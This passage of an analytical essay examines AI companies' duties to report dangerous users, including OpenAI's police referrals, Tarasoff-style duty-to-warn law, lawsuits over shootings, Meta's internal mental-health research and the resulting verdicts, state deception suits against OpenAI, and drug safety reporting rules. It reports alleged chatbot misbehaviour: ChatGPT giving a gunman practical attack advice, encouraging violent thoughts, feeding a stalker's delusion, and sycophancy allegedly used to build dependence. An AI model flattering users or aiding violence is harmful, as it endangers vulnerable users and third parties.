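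|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 3 | 7 | 47 |
| Looser | 1,000 | 7 | 3 | 993 |
| Every flagged account | 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 9,990 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the looser one catches four more attackers but also sends the police to 946 more people who would have hurt nobody, or about 237 for each extra attacker. Reporting everyone catches the last three attackers and adds 2,999 false reports for each of them. The police will not stop every attacker reported to them. If they stop half, the looser threshold produces 473 extra false reports for each extra attack prevented.

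Whether 473 is too many depends on what happens to those people. If a local officer stops by for a calm conversation, most of us would probably accept that many visits to prevent a school shooting. If armed officers break down doors, or if the visit leaves a police record that makes someone lose a job, we could easily decide that 473 is too many. A company choosing a threshold needs to know what the police do with its reports, which will vary by country.

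OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is about one for every six million users, so the threshold is still high. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with any earlier quarter.

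Referrals can turn out very differently. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a USA Today story, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police found that he had also been harassing and threatening her directly. He pleaded guilty in August to three felony charges and received eight years' probation. In Brazil, a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son spent 54 days in custody after a referral from OpenAI. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

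The Brazilian lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies, and a Florida officer described the records there the same way. Leaving out the replies seems like a mistake, because a violent sentence can mean something quite different if ChatGPT has just proposed writing a thriller. The replies would also show whether ChatGPT had encouraged the user.

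OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing particular figures. The most useful figures would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat and the number of known attackers whom OpenAI had flagged but not reported. Outsiders could use them to roughly estimate the precision and recall of the whole process, including the decisions made by people.

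### *Tarasoff* and the special relationship

American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, even if they can see the danger. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A student at Berkeley had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They detained him, decided he was rational, and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

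The court held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The duty can arise from constructive as well as actual knowledge.

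But knowledge alone does not create the duty. The court based it on the special relationship between therapist and patient. It dismissed the claim against the campus police, who had known about the threat and held the killer for a while, because they had no such relationship with him or the victim.

California has since kept the duty narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood, and he then killed one. The court found no duty to warn, partly because the threat did not target an identifiable person. Under a state statute, psychotherapists can now be liable for failing to protect others only if a patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If the Tumbler Ridge chats identified no intended victim, even a therapist who had read them might have owed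 no duty under this statute.

OpenAI resembles a therapist in that people tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else, and the company employs staff to judge whether those users are dangerous. But no professional had agreed to treat this user, and OpenAI controlled only her account, which she replaced. A plaintiff might cite a 2018 decision in which the California Supreme Court found that universities have a special relationship with their students, because students depend on them and they have some control over campus life. But the victim in that case was a student, and the people of Tumbler Ridge had no comparable relationship with OpenAI.

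Plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by setting up a review process. A duty can arise when someone undertakes to protect others and does it carelessly, but usually only if the carelessness increases the danger or somebody relies on the undertaking. The RCMP could hardly have relied on OpenAI's review of this account, because it did not know about the review.

The plaintiffs' best argument probably doesn't depend on a special relationship. Courts require one when a defendant merely failed to protect people from a danger it had not created, but a defendant whose own conduct made the danger worse owes ordinary care regardless. If ChatGPT's replies encouraged or helped the attacker, the plaintiffs can sue over those replies as well as OpenAI's decision not to call the police.

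### The suits over Tumbler Ridge and Florida State

British Columbia announced its suit against OpenAI on September 21, 2026, and filed it in California. The complaint, brought by Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Survivors, witnesses and victims' families are also suing, alleging negligence.

Months before the province sued, O'Leary, speaking for OpenAI, said that nothing the company could see in June 2025 met its threshold, and that it has to protect the privacy of the vast majority of people who use ChatGPT responsibly. Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. His apology is not an admission that OpenAI had a legal duty to call.

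The province's claim about the call is plausible as worded. A call in June would have given the RCMP eight months to speak to the user and ask about guns in the home. But to win on negligence, plaintiffs normally have to show that a call probably *would* have prevented the attack, which is much harder to prove. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist called the police, and his patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

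In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues more broadly that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and did not owe anyone a warning that might have stopped him, Law360 reports. The gunman killed two people and wounded six, and prosecutors say that ChatGPT gave him practical advice about the attack. The widow of one victim is suing the company for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among other claims (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told the court the First Amendment does not protect the company.

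OpenAI can argue much more plausibly that it could not have known about the danger in Florida than in Tumbler Ridge, where its reviewers had read the messages. But its software flagged the Tumbler Ridge account only two months after the Florida shooting. This weakens the Florida argument a little, because the company could evidently detect some conversations about violence by then. The Florida chats may have looked more innocent, or the software may have been new. Either would help OpenAI, and its internal records should show whether either is true.

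A third suit comes closer to *Tarasoff* because it involves identifiable people. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but neither warned the people named in his chats nor suspended his access, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She says the company had earlier deactivated his account after flagging it for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". OpenAI says it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments. If the allegations are true, OpenAI had names, so Doe's claim would avoid the problem that defeated the one in *Thompson*. Doe would still need to establish a special relationship or show that ChatGPT itself made the man more dangerous.

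### The order to release the chats

OpenAI refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with British Columbia, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). It has also gone to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents, The Canadian Press reported in October in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

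On December 3, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that the chats be released on December 8 with narrow redactions. The most sensitive passages will stay out of the public file while the two sides work out a proposal for sealing them. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for secrecy, but the RCMP had not asked for it and the province opposed it. Corley called ChatGPT's responses to the user "a central issue" in the cases, which fits the theory that the product itself added to the danger.

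She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. This could affect decisions well beyond this case, because the act lets a provider volunteer messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. A company that thinks the act covers it therefore has a reason to wait until a threat looks urgent. If the act does not apply, the company no longer has that reason to wait. But Corley did not rule that the act never covers chatbots, and another court may disagree with her finding.

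The chats will show what OpenAI's reviewers could have read in June 2025. The plaintiffs will need the employees' messages from the internal debate to learn how the reviewers interpreted those chats.

### The case against reporting more

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues that making companies liable for failing to report their users would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch users more closely. If the threshold for reporting is too low, innocent users could face police investigations. He also doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots, since the same reasoning applies to companies that handle text messages, emails and documents stored online. Geist accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but thinks OpenAI's conduct should be judged by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

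I would not dismiss any of this, but a company can follow a bad process faithfully.

People in distress may also stop confiding. In his dissent in *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark warned that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hold things back, and that more violence would follow. The economist Griffin Edwards found some evidence for this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), which compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients had increased homicides by about 5%. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, but it is a reason to take seriously the possibility that a reporting duty could lead to more deaths.

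It is unclear how far this carries over to chatbots. Talking to a good therapist can make a violent person less dangerous, but in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases. On the other hand, many people talk to a chatbot because they think nobody else will find out. Someone who is suicidal may read that OpenAI reports users to the police and not realize that its policy on self-harm is different. ChatGPT could explain the difference at the start of a conversation about suicide.

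OpenAI could also look for the effect in its own data by checking whether the share of users who mentioned distress fell, particularly in Canada, in the weeks after news of the Tumbler Ridge ban broke in late February 2026. The shooting itself may have changed what people talked about, but a large and lasting fall would be a warning.

### Canada's response

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. Justice Minister Sean Fraser complained of "systemic issues" in how the company assessed the credibility and imminence of threats, and threatened to legislate unless it changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The government also reconvened an expert panel on online harms, The Logic reported. OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people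 who return after a ban. In late May, Giansante wrote that there was still no clear legal framework requiring AI companies to alert the authorities.

She compares AI companies with banks, which must report transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorist financing. The comparison is a good one, and its most useful part may be that Canadian banks report to a government agency, FINTRAC, whose analysts decide what to pass on to the police. A false report therefore usually takes up some of an analyst's time without sending an officer to anyone's home.

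Chatbot companies already make similar reports about apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires online services to report to a national clearinghouse. OpenAI sent the clearinghouse 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. These cases are easier to judge because the material itself is illegal, so the company doesn't have to predict what a user will do.

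Ministers and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone called the police. OpenAI could then use a much lower threshold for its first report without sending officers to hundreds of people who had done nothing. Geist's worry about surveillance would remain, because more strangers would read private chats. The experts would also need strict limits on what they could keep.

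## Meta's internal research and the lawsuits built on it

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI are still trying to obtain employees' messages to one another about users in trouble. Plaintiffs suing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have had a good deal of similar evidence for some time. Meta's researchers studied whether its products made people unhappy, and some of their findings came out through a former employee and later through the courts. In 2026 the suits against Meta produced verdicts and a settlement worth billions of dollars, and state attorneys general are now trying the same legal theory against OpenAI.

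### What the Instagram studies asked teenagers

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company in May 2021. That September, the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on the documents, including one about Instagram's effect on teenagers. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October.

Facebook's researchers had held focus groups and interviews with about 40 teenagers in 2019 and surveyed about 2,500 more in the United States and Britain. In another survey, Instagram users reported which of 12 problems, such as loneliness, anxiety and poor body image, they had recently had, and whether Instagram had made each one better, worse or no different. By 2021, according to the Journal, the company was surveying tens of thousands of people and matching their answers to records of how long they spent on Instagram and what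 they saw there.

One slide summarized a result as "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Teenagers in the focus groups blamed Instagram, unprompted, for rising anxiety and depression.

Facebook replied that the Journal had read the research selectively. The one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. On the other 11 problems, more of the girls affected said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Only about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed said they had suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram. Facebook also pointed out that some findings came from just 40 teenagers, and that the research did not measure whether Instagram caused the problems.

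The first point is right, and the slide's wording was careless. The complaint about small samples is weaker. Anya Kamenetz reported for NPR, in *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think about teens and mental health* (2021), that the one-in-three figure came from about 150 girls. With a random sample of that size, the true share would probably lie between 26% and 41%, and even the low end of that range is not reassuring. Forty interviews are enough to show that a complaint exists, though too few to estimate what percentage of users share it.

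A more serious problem is that the teenagers were guessing about cause. A girl who feels bad after an hour on Instagram cannot know how she would have felt after an hour of something else. Facebook's reply has the same problem, because its evidence that Instagram helped lonely and anxious girls came from answers to the same question. The surveys could not show whether Instagram harmed or helped people, but they gave Facebook a strong reason to run an experiment. It had already tried one by the time Haugen left.

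### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study, code-named Project Mercury, of what happens when people deactivate Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. This account comes from a court filing in which lawyers for US school districts quoted internal documents that Meta had handed over in the case. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the filing.

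The plaintiffs allege that Meta called off further work, did not publish the findings, and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. At least one researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that keeping quiet would be like the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

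Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, answered that the company stopped the research because the study's method was flawed. He said the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" and that the full record would show a decade of research and real changes to protect teenagers.

It is unclear how high in the company the researchers' view went. KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*, another copy of the same Reuters story, says that staff assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. Insurance Journal's copy attributes that view to an unnamed staffer and does not mention Clegg in this connection. If the researchers did tell Clegg, a very senior executive had actual knowledge of the result, which would help a plaintiff seeking punitive damages far more than an argument among researchers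 would.

The statement to Congress is less clearly false than the plaintiffs suggest. As the filing describes it, Mercury measured how leaving Facebook affected its users, not teenage girls in particular, and a company can't quantify harm to a whole population from one short study. But members of Congress who asked whether Meta's products hurt girls would surely have wanted to know that the company had run an experiment on well-being and disliked the results.

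### How good was Meta's objection?

Meta's point about the media narrative was a reasonable scientific objection. Researchers running a drug trial can use a placebo so that nobody knows who is getting the medicine, but people who quit Facebook for a study know they have quit. If they have read for years that social media makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better without it. They may then report feeling better, either because the expectation lifted their mood or because they thought the researchers wanted that answer.

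Researchers can also test this objection by asking people before the experiment what they expect to happen. If people who expected no benefit improve as much as everyone else, expectation is probably not the main cause. Researchers can also use measures that depend less on opinion, such as sleep records, or keep people off Facebook for longer to see whether the improvement lasts after the novelty wears off. Meta could easily have afforded all of this. Its objection was a good reason to distrust a first result, but not to stop the research.

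Published experiments have found effects in the same direction. Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), they report that well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations compared with a control group. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.)

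A team that included Meta employees ran a similar experiment with about 35,000 people around the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) compares people who stayed off for six weeks with people who stayed off for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. Exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect.

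These effects are small. If someone picked one person at random from each Facebook group, the one who had taken the longer break would be in the better mood only about 52% of the time. Participants also knew what they had given up, so expecting to feel better could explain part of the improvement. If half of the people who quit reported an improvement of 0.1 only because they expected one, the average for everyone who quit would rise by 0.05, which is about what the 2020 experiment found.

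Together, the experiments suggest that Mercury's result was not due to chance, and that quitting probably helps the average user a little. Even with such a small average effect, a few people could be seriously harmed, but neither Mercury nor the later studies show how many.

The 2020 experiment weakens both sides' arguments. Meta took part in this large study, which used much the same method as Mercury, so it can hardly have thought the method worthless. But a company determined to hide all such evidence would not have invited outside academics to collect more. The results on mood appeared in 2025, after the states had sued.

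### The verdicts of 2026

The Journal, a Colorado newspaper, traces the states' case against Meta to the 2021 reports about what the company knew. The states sued in October 2023, and similar claims by families, school districts and New Mexico went ahead separately. Several reached a decisive stage in 2026.

| Date | Case | Result | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | New Mexico, child safety | Jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law | $375 million |
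| March 25 | Personal injury, Los Angeles | Jury found Meta and YouTube negligent | $6 million |
| August 6 | New Mexico, child safety | Judge ordered Meta to fund remedies | $567 million |
| August 26 | States' suit, Oakland | Settlement during trial | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion |
| October 21 | New Mexico, privacy and other promises | Judge set penalty after a jury verdict | $25 billion |

The first New Mexico verdict depended heavily on what Meta had told the public. The jury penalized the company for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes the verdict as a finding that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026)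 reports that in August a judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay for treatment and prevention.

The Los Angeles case was about negligent design, so Meta's public statements were less central. The award was also far smaller, mainly because the two kinds of case calculate awards differently. Damages in a personal injury suit depend on what happened to the person who sued. New Mexico's law lets the state collect up to $5,000 per violation, and 75,000 violations at that maximum come to exactly $375 million.

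School districts have a third kind of claim, for the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* reports that Meta settled with the Breathitt County School District and that the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would keep pursuing the claims of the remaining 1,200 districts.

### The $25 billion penalty and the appeal

New Mexico's second case was mainly about privacy and did not involve mental health, but it shows how much a company can lose when its public promises conflict with what it knows internally. The state sued after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica harvested personal data from millions of Facebook users. Jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders about data, hate speech, misinformation and internal policies were misleading. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation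 is too powerful'* that Judge Francis Mathew found Facebook kept making its promises after employees had warned that it could not keep them. For example, Facebook promised after the scandal to tell users when apps had misused their data, but it sent notices about only two apps out of thousands.

The penalty is open to challenge because of how the jury counted violations. It multiplied the misleading statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them, and reached almost 43.9 million. That implies an average audience of about 1.7 million per statement, in a state of 2.1 million people. At $5,000 a violation, Meta would have owed $219 billion. Mathew cut the sum to $25 billion, or about $570 a violation.

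Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova, thinks the judgment's weakest point is the lack of proof that any particular person saw the statements. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara, suspects a lot of double counting, since the same entity can deceive the same person only so many times. Both spoke to Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*. If the court had counted each member of that average audience once, the maximum penalty would have been about $8.4 billion.

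Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal. It argues that New Mexico never showed that Meta's statements misled any consumer, and that such a large penalty violates constitutional limits on fines. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told reporters that an appeal could take three or four years, with interest accruing at 15% a year. An appeals court could easily cut the penalty and still uphold the finding of deception.

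### The August settlement

The states' trial opened in Oakland on August 18. It covered consumer protection claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, and claims by 29 states that Meta had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in the first week that the company consistently put profits ahead of safety. Meta settled on August 26.

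Reports of the settlement sum differ because they count different things. The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that Texas announced its own settlement of more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion. Meta must pay the main group about $12 billion regardless, and the other $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on similar obligations, including payments of their own.

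Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to changes including a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. The agreement sets no standard of care for companies elsewhere, and private suits and the school districts' claims can continue.

The terms on research and disclosure are weaker than the product changes. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, but only to check whether the company is carrying out the agreement. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the auditor must publish an executive summary of each final report but can leave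 out anything Meta considers confidential business information. Parents will therefore learn whether Meta built what it promised, but much less about whether their children are better off. Béjar wants someone independent to measure the harm young people experience.

The pop-up messages that will interrupt long sessions are a useful exception. Meta must give the auditor data on how well they work, with separate figures for teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and those who average at least 90. Most of the chatbot research lacks separate figures for heavy users, although the public may never see Meta's figures either.

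Meta (2026) also announced that the agreement would establish an independent research foundation, and that Meta would give it data from users who consented. PPC Land found no such foundation in the signed agreement or the court's judgment, so the states may be unable to enforce the promise. Even if Meta keeps it, users who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse, and the foundation may not see studies that Meta has already done.

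Meta also accepted an injunction against misleading statements about its teen safety features. This term most directly addresses the deception that was the main issue in the case, but the states made it hard to use. It covers only statements made after the settlement took effect. A majority of a six-member committee of attorneys general must agree before any state can enforce it, and the committee must first give Meta 30 days' notice and a chance to correct the statement.

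The settlement also cut short the best opportunity to test Meta's account of its own research in open court. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that her organization would have preferred this trial to continue so the public could hear more about what Meta knew and when. By settling, the states got faster changes and guaranteed money, and avoided the risk of losing at trial. But nobody cross-examined Mark Zuckerberg, and the court never decided whether Meta had deceived the public in these states.

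### How a safety claim becomes deceptive

The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement Forcing Meta to Redesign Instagram* (2026) alleges that Meta knew what its apps were doing to children's mental health "while telling parents and the public something different." California brought its version of this claim under the state's false advertising law and its unfair competition law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

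Under such laws, a company deceives consumers if it makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something important to them. A state generally does not have to prove that anyone relied on the claim or was injured by it. The state therefore avoids the hardest problem in a case like the Raines', proving what caused one person's death.

Internal research can help the state show that a public claim was false or had no basis, and that the company knew. That knowledge affects the size of the penalty in states such as New Mexico, which fines companies for willful violations.

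No general rule of US law requires an internet company to publish its research on whether its product makes people unhappy. If Meta had said nothing about safety, the states could not easily have sued it for deception just for keeping Project Mercury private. But a company that speaks must not mislead people by telling only part of the truth. In March 2021, before the Haugen documents came out, Zuckerberg told Congress that the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. Some research did show this, including some of Meta's, but he left out what the company's own surveys had found about girls with poor body image.

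(Testimony to Congress is an awkward basis for a consumer claim, because the speaker is addressing lawmakers and courts give such speech special protection. The same sentence in an advertisement or a guide for parents would be much easier to attack.)

The states' complaint against Meta contrasts its published figures on harmful content with its internal surveys. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta reported that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram. In an internal survey that year, 28.3% of users said they had seen bullying there in the past week. The two figures could both be true, even though the second is about 500 times the first. If 0.055% of views are of bullying and it is spread evenly, someone who sees 600 posts a week has about a 28% chance of seeing at least one such post.

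The state has to persuade a jury that a parent who read "0.05%" would have thought bullying was rare on Instagram, and that Meta knew from its survey that users saw it often. It does not necessarily have to prove that the figure itself was false. Meta can reply that it clearly labeled the figure as a share of views, and that users may call something bullying when it does not break the rules. A jury could reasonably accept that reply. Publishing the survey result alongside the 0.05% figure would have avoided the dispute.

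Vague statements are harder to attack because courts usually treat a claim like "we care about your safety" as promotional talk that nobody takes literally. A court can check a statement such as "we test every model for sycophancy before release", which would have been false at OpenAI in April 2025. The theory therefore gives companies a reason to keep their safety claims vague, and perhaps to avoid research that might contradict them.

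### The states sue OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They sued separately, but they share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a repost of a Platformer story, describes New Mexico's child safety case against Meta as the template for their suits. Texas later sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Like the eight, Texas relies on consumer protection law.

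The main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI had no basis for claiming its products were safe. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints say OpenAI created a false impression through its largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The complaints also allege that OpenAI falsely described ChatGPT as generally trustworthy and reliable.

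The states cite whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs as evidence of what OpenAI knew, and say their statements should have made the company aware of the dangers. They allege that OpenAI still rushed from one model release to the next without enough safety testing. They also allege that it deliberately used sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and build dependence. This goes further than OpenAI's own account of the April 2025 update, which describes the flattery as unintended.

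The states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They have also asked the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That request has little to do with whether parents were misled about a chatbot, and a judge may well refuse it for that reason alone.

OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry rather than just one company. Newsroom America expects OpenAI to make arguments similar to Meta's in court: that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that OpenAI has added strong protections over the past year.

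None of these arguments fully answers the deception claim. The First Amendment may protect some of what ChatGPT says to users, but it does not protect a company that misleads customers about its own product. The argument that users were already in crisis matters more, because if ChatGPT made nobody worse, a claim that it was safe would be much closer to true. But many of the complaints' examples, such as dangerous medical advice, concern things ChatGPT told people, and a state can prove those without showing that they caused anyone's death. New protections may reduce the penalty or the need for an injunction, but they do not change whether earlier statements were true.

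### Where the comparison with Meta is weak

OpenAI published several of its worst findings, including the study with MIT and the October 2025 estimates of users in distress. The estimates gave figures for messages as well as users, which avoids the kind of mismatch the states complained of at Meta. The states can use these publications to prove what OpenAI knew from those dates onward, but will struggle to argue that it concealed the findings.

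OpenAI also does not appear to have run an experiment like Meta's Project Mercury, since its trial with MIT had no group that went without a chatbot. A general claim that ChatGPT was good for people may have been poorly supported in 2025, but no known OpenAI experiment had contradicted it.

The states have a stronger basis for a case in what OpenAI knew about the chatbot's behavior, because a company can learn that its model fails a safety test without experimenting on people. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had learned its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. If it had known this for a year and had meanwhile told parents without qualification that ChatGPT handled talk of suicide safely, the states would have a case very like the one against Meta. They would need to show when OpenAI learned of the weakness and exactly what it said in public before the disclosure.

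Two other episodes could fit the theory. One is the rollback of April 2025, when OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced although Altman thought it too sycophantic. But he had said so on X, so it is hard to call his opinion hidden. The other, GPT-4o's retirement in 2026, looks more promising for the states because OpenAI's announcement left out the concern about harm that officials had raised in internal meetings. OpenAI could answer that Altman had already said publicly that the model was harming some users.

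The whistleblowers' warnings may turn out to be weaker evidence than Meta's documents. A former employee can testify that colleagues were worried, but a general worry about rushed testing does not contradict any particular statement. In New Mexico's privacy case, the judge could compare specific promises with specific warnings that the company could not keep them. The states suing OpenAI will need similar pairs of promises and warnings. They will have trouble finding them for the broader parts of their complaints, because a broken pledge about computing power is deceptive only if OpenAI did not intend to keep it when making it, or kept repeating it after abandoning it.

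OpenAI has also had less time than Meta. The statements in the New Mexico privacy case spanned more than 11 years, while ChatGPT has existed for four. OpenAI retrained its models on conversations about suicide within months of the first lawsuit over a death. That will make it harder to prove that the company willfully misled people. Courts may expect a response that fast from now on. Jennifer King, a fellow at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the Meta settlement is a warning to AI developers that they will not get five to seven years to work out how to treat children.

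The states have an easier case against OpenAI than they had against Meta in one respect, because ChatGPT writes its own replies and can make claims about itself, whereas Meta mostly showed teenagers what other people had posted. If ChatGPT tells a lonely 15-year-old that it loves her or will always keep her secrets, a court might treat that as a false statement by OpenAI about its product. The state could then prove the deception from the chat alone, although it would probably still need evidence from inside the company to show that it was willful.

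## Drug safety reporting and the Vioxx case

A drug company has much less freedom to keep findings private than Meta had with Project Mercury. It must look for harm for as long as it sells a drug, report some serious cases to the government within days, and warn doctors and patients without waiting for proof that the drug is the cause. This work is called pharmacovigilance.

Drug safety reporting has a mixed record. In 2000 a large trial found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, than among people taking an older drug. Merck told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the result and kept selling Vioxx for four and a half years.

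### What a drug company must report

The main US rule is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. It covers any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related", including accidental and deliberate overdoses, abuse, withdrawal symptoms and a drug's failure to work. A company therefore cannot leave a death out of its reports on the grounds that the patient ignored the instructions. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use may help it in court, but under a rule like this it would not excuse the company from reporting his death.

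Regulators and drug companies agree on common standards through an international council, the ICH. Its latest text on individual reports, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect in the European Union in March 2026. A valid report needs four elements:

1. an adverse event, or in some cases a related problem such as a medication error
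2. a suspect drug
3. an identifiable patient
4. an identifiable reporter, such as a doctor, the patient or a relative

"Identifiable" means only that there is evidence of a real person. The patient's age or sex is enough, and the reporter may stay anonymous, but a username alone is not enough for either. A letter saying that "a few patients" felt ill does not count until the company can link the illness to a particular patient. If an element is missing, the company should try to get it.

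The reporting deadline depends on whether the event was serious and whether it was unexpected. An event is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors can also judge other events serious if the patient may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes, and the US rule lists drug dependency as an example. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis.

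A US company must report an event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days. Suppose a nurse phones on June 1 to say that a 60-year-old man taking the company's new painkiller has died of liver failure, which is not on the label. The call contains all four elements, so the company must report the death by June 16, even if the man drank heavily and the nurse doubts the drug killed him. The company must also investigate, report any new information within another 15 days, and keep a record of its efforts if it learns nothing more. Such events in the company's own follow-up studies need a 15-day report only if the company concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused them.

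The company submits other events to the FDA in periodic reports, every quarter for the first three years after approval and then every year. Each report must list what the company has done because of adverse events since the last one, such as changing the label or starting a study. If it has done nothing, the report must say that. The company must also keep its records, including raw data, for ten years.

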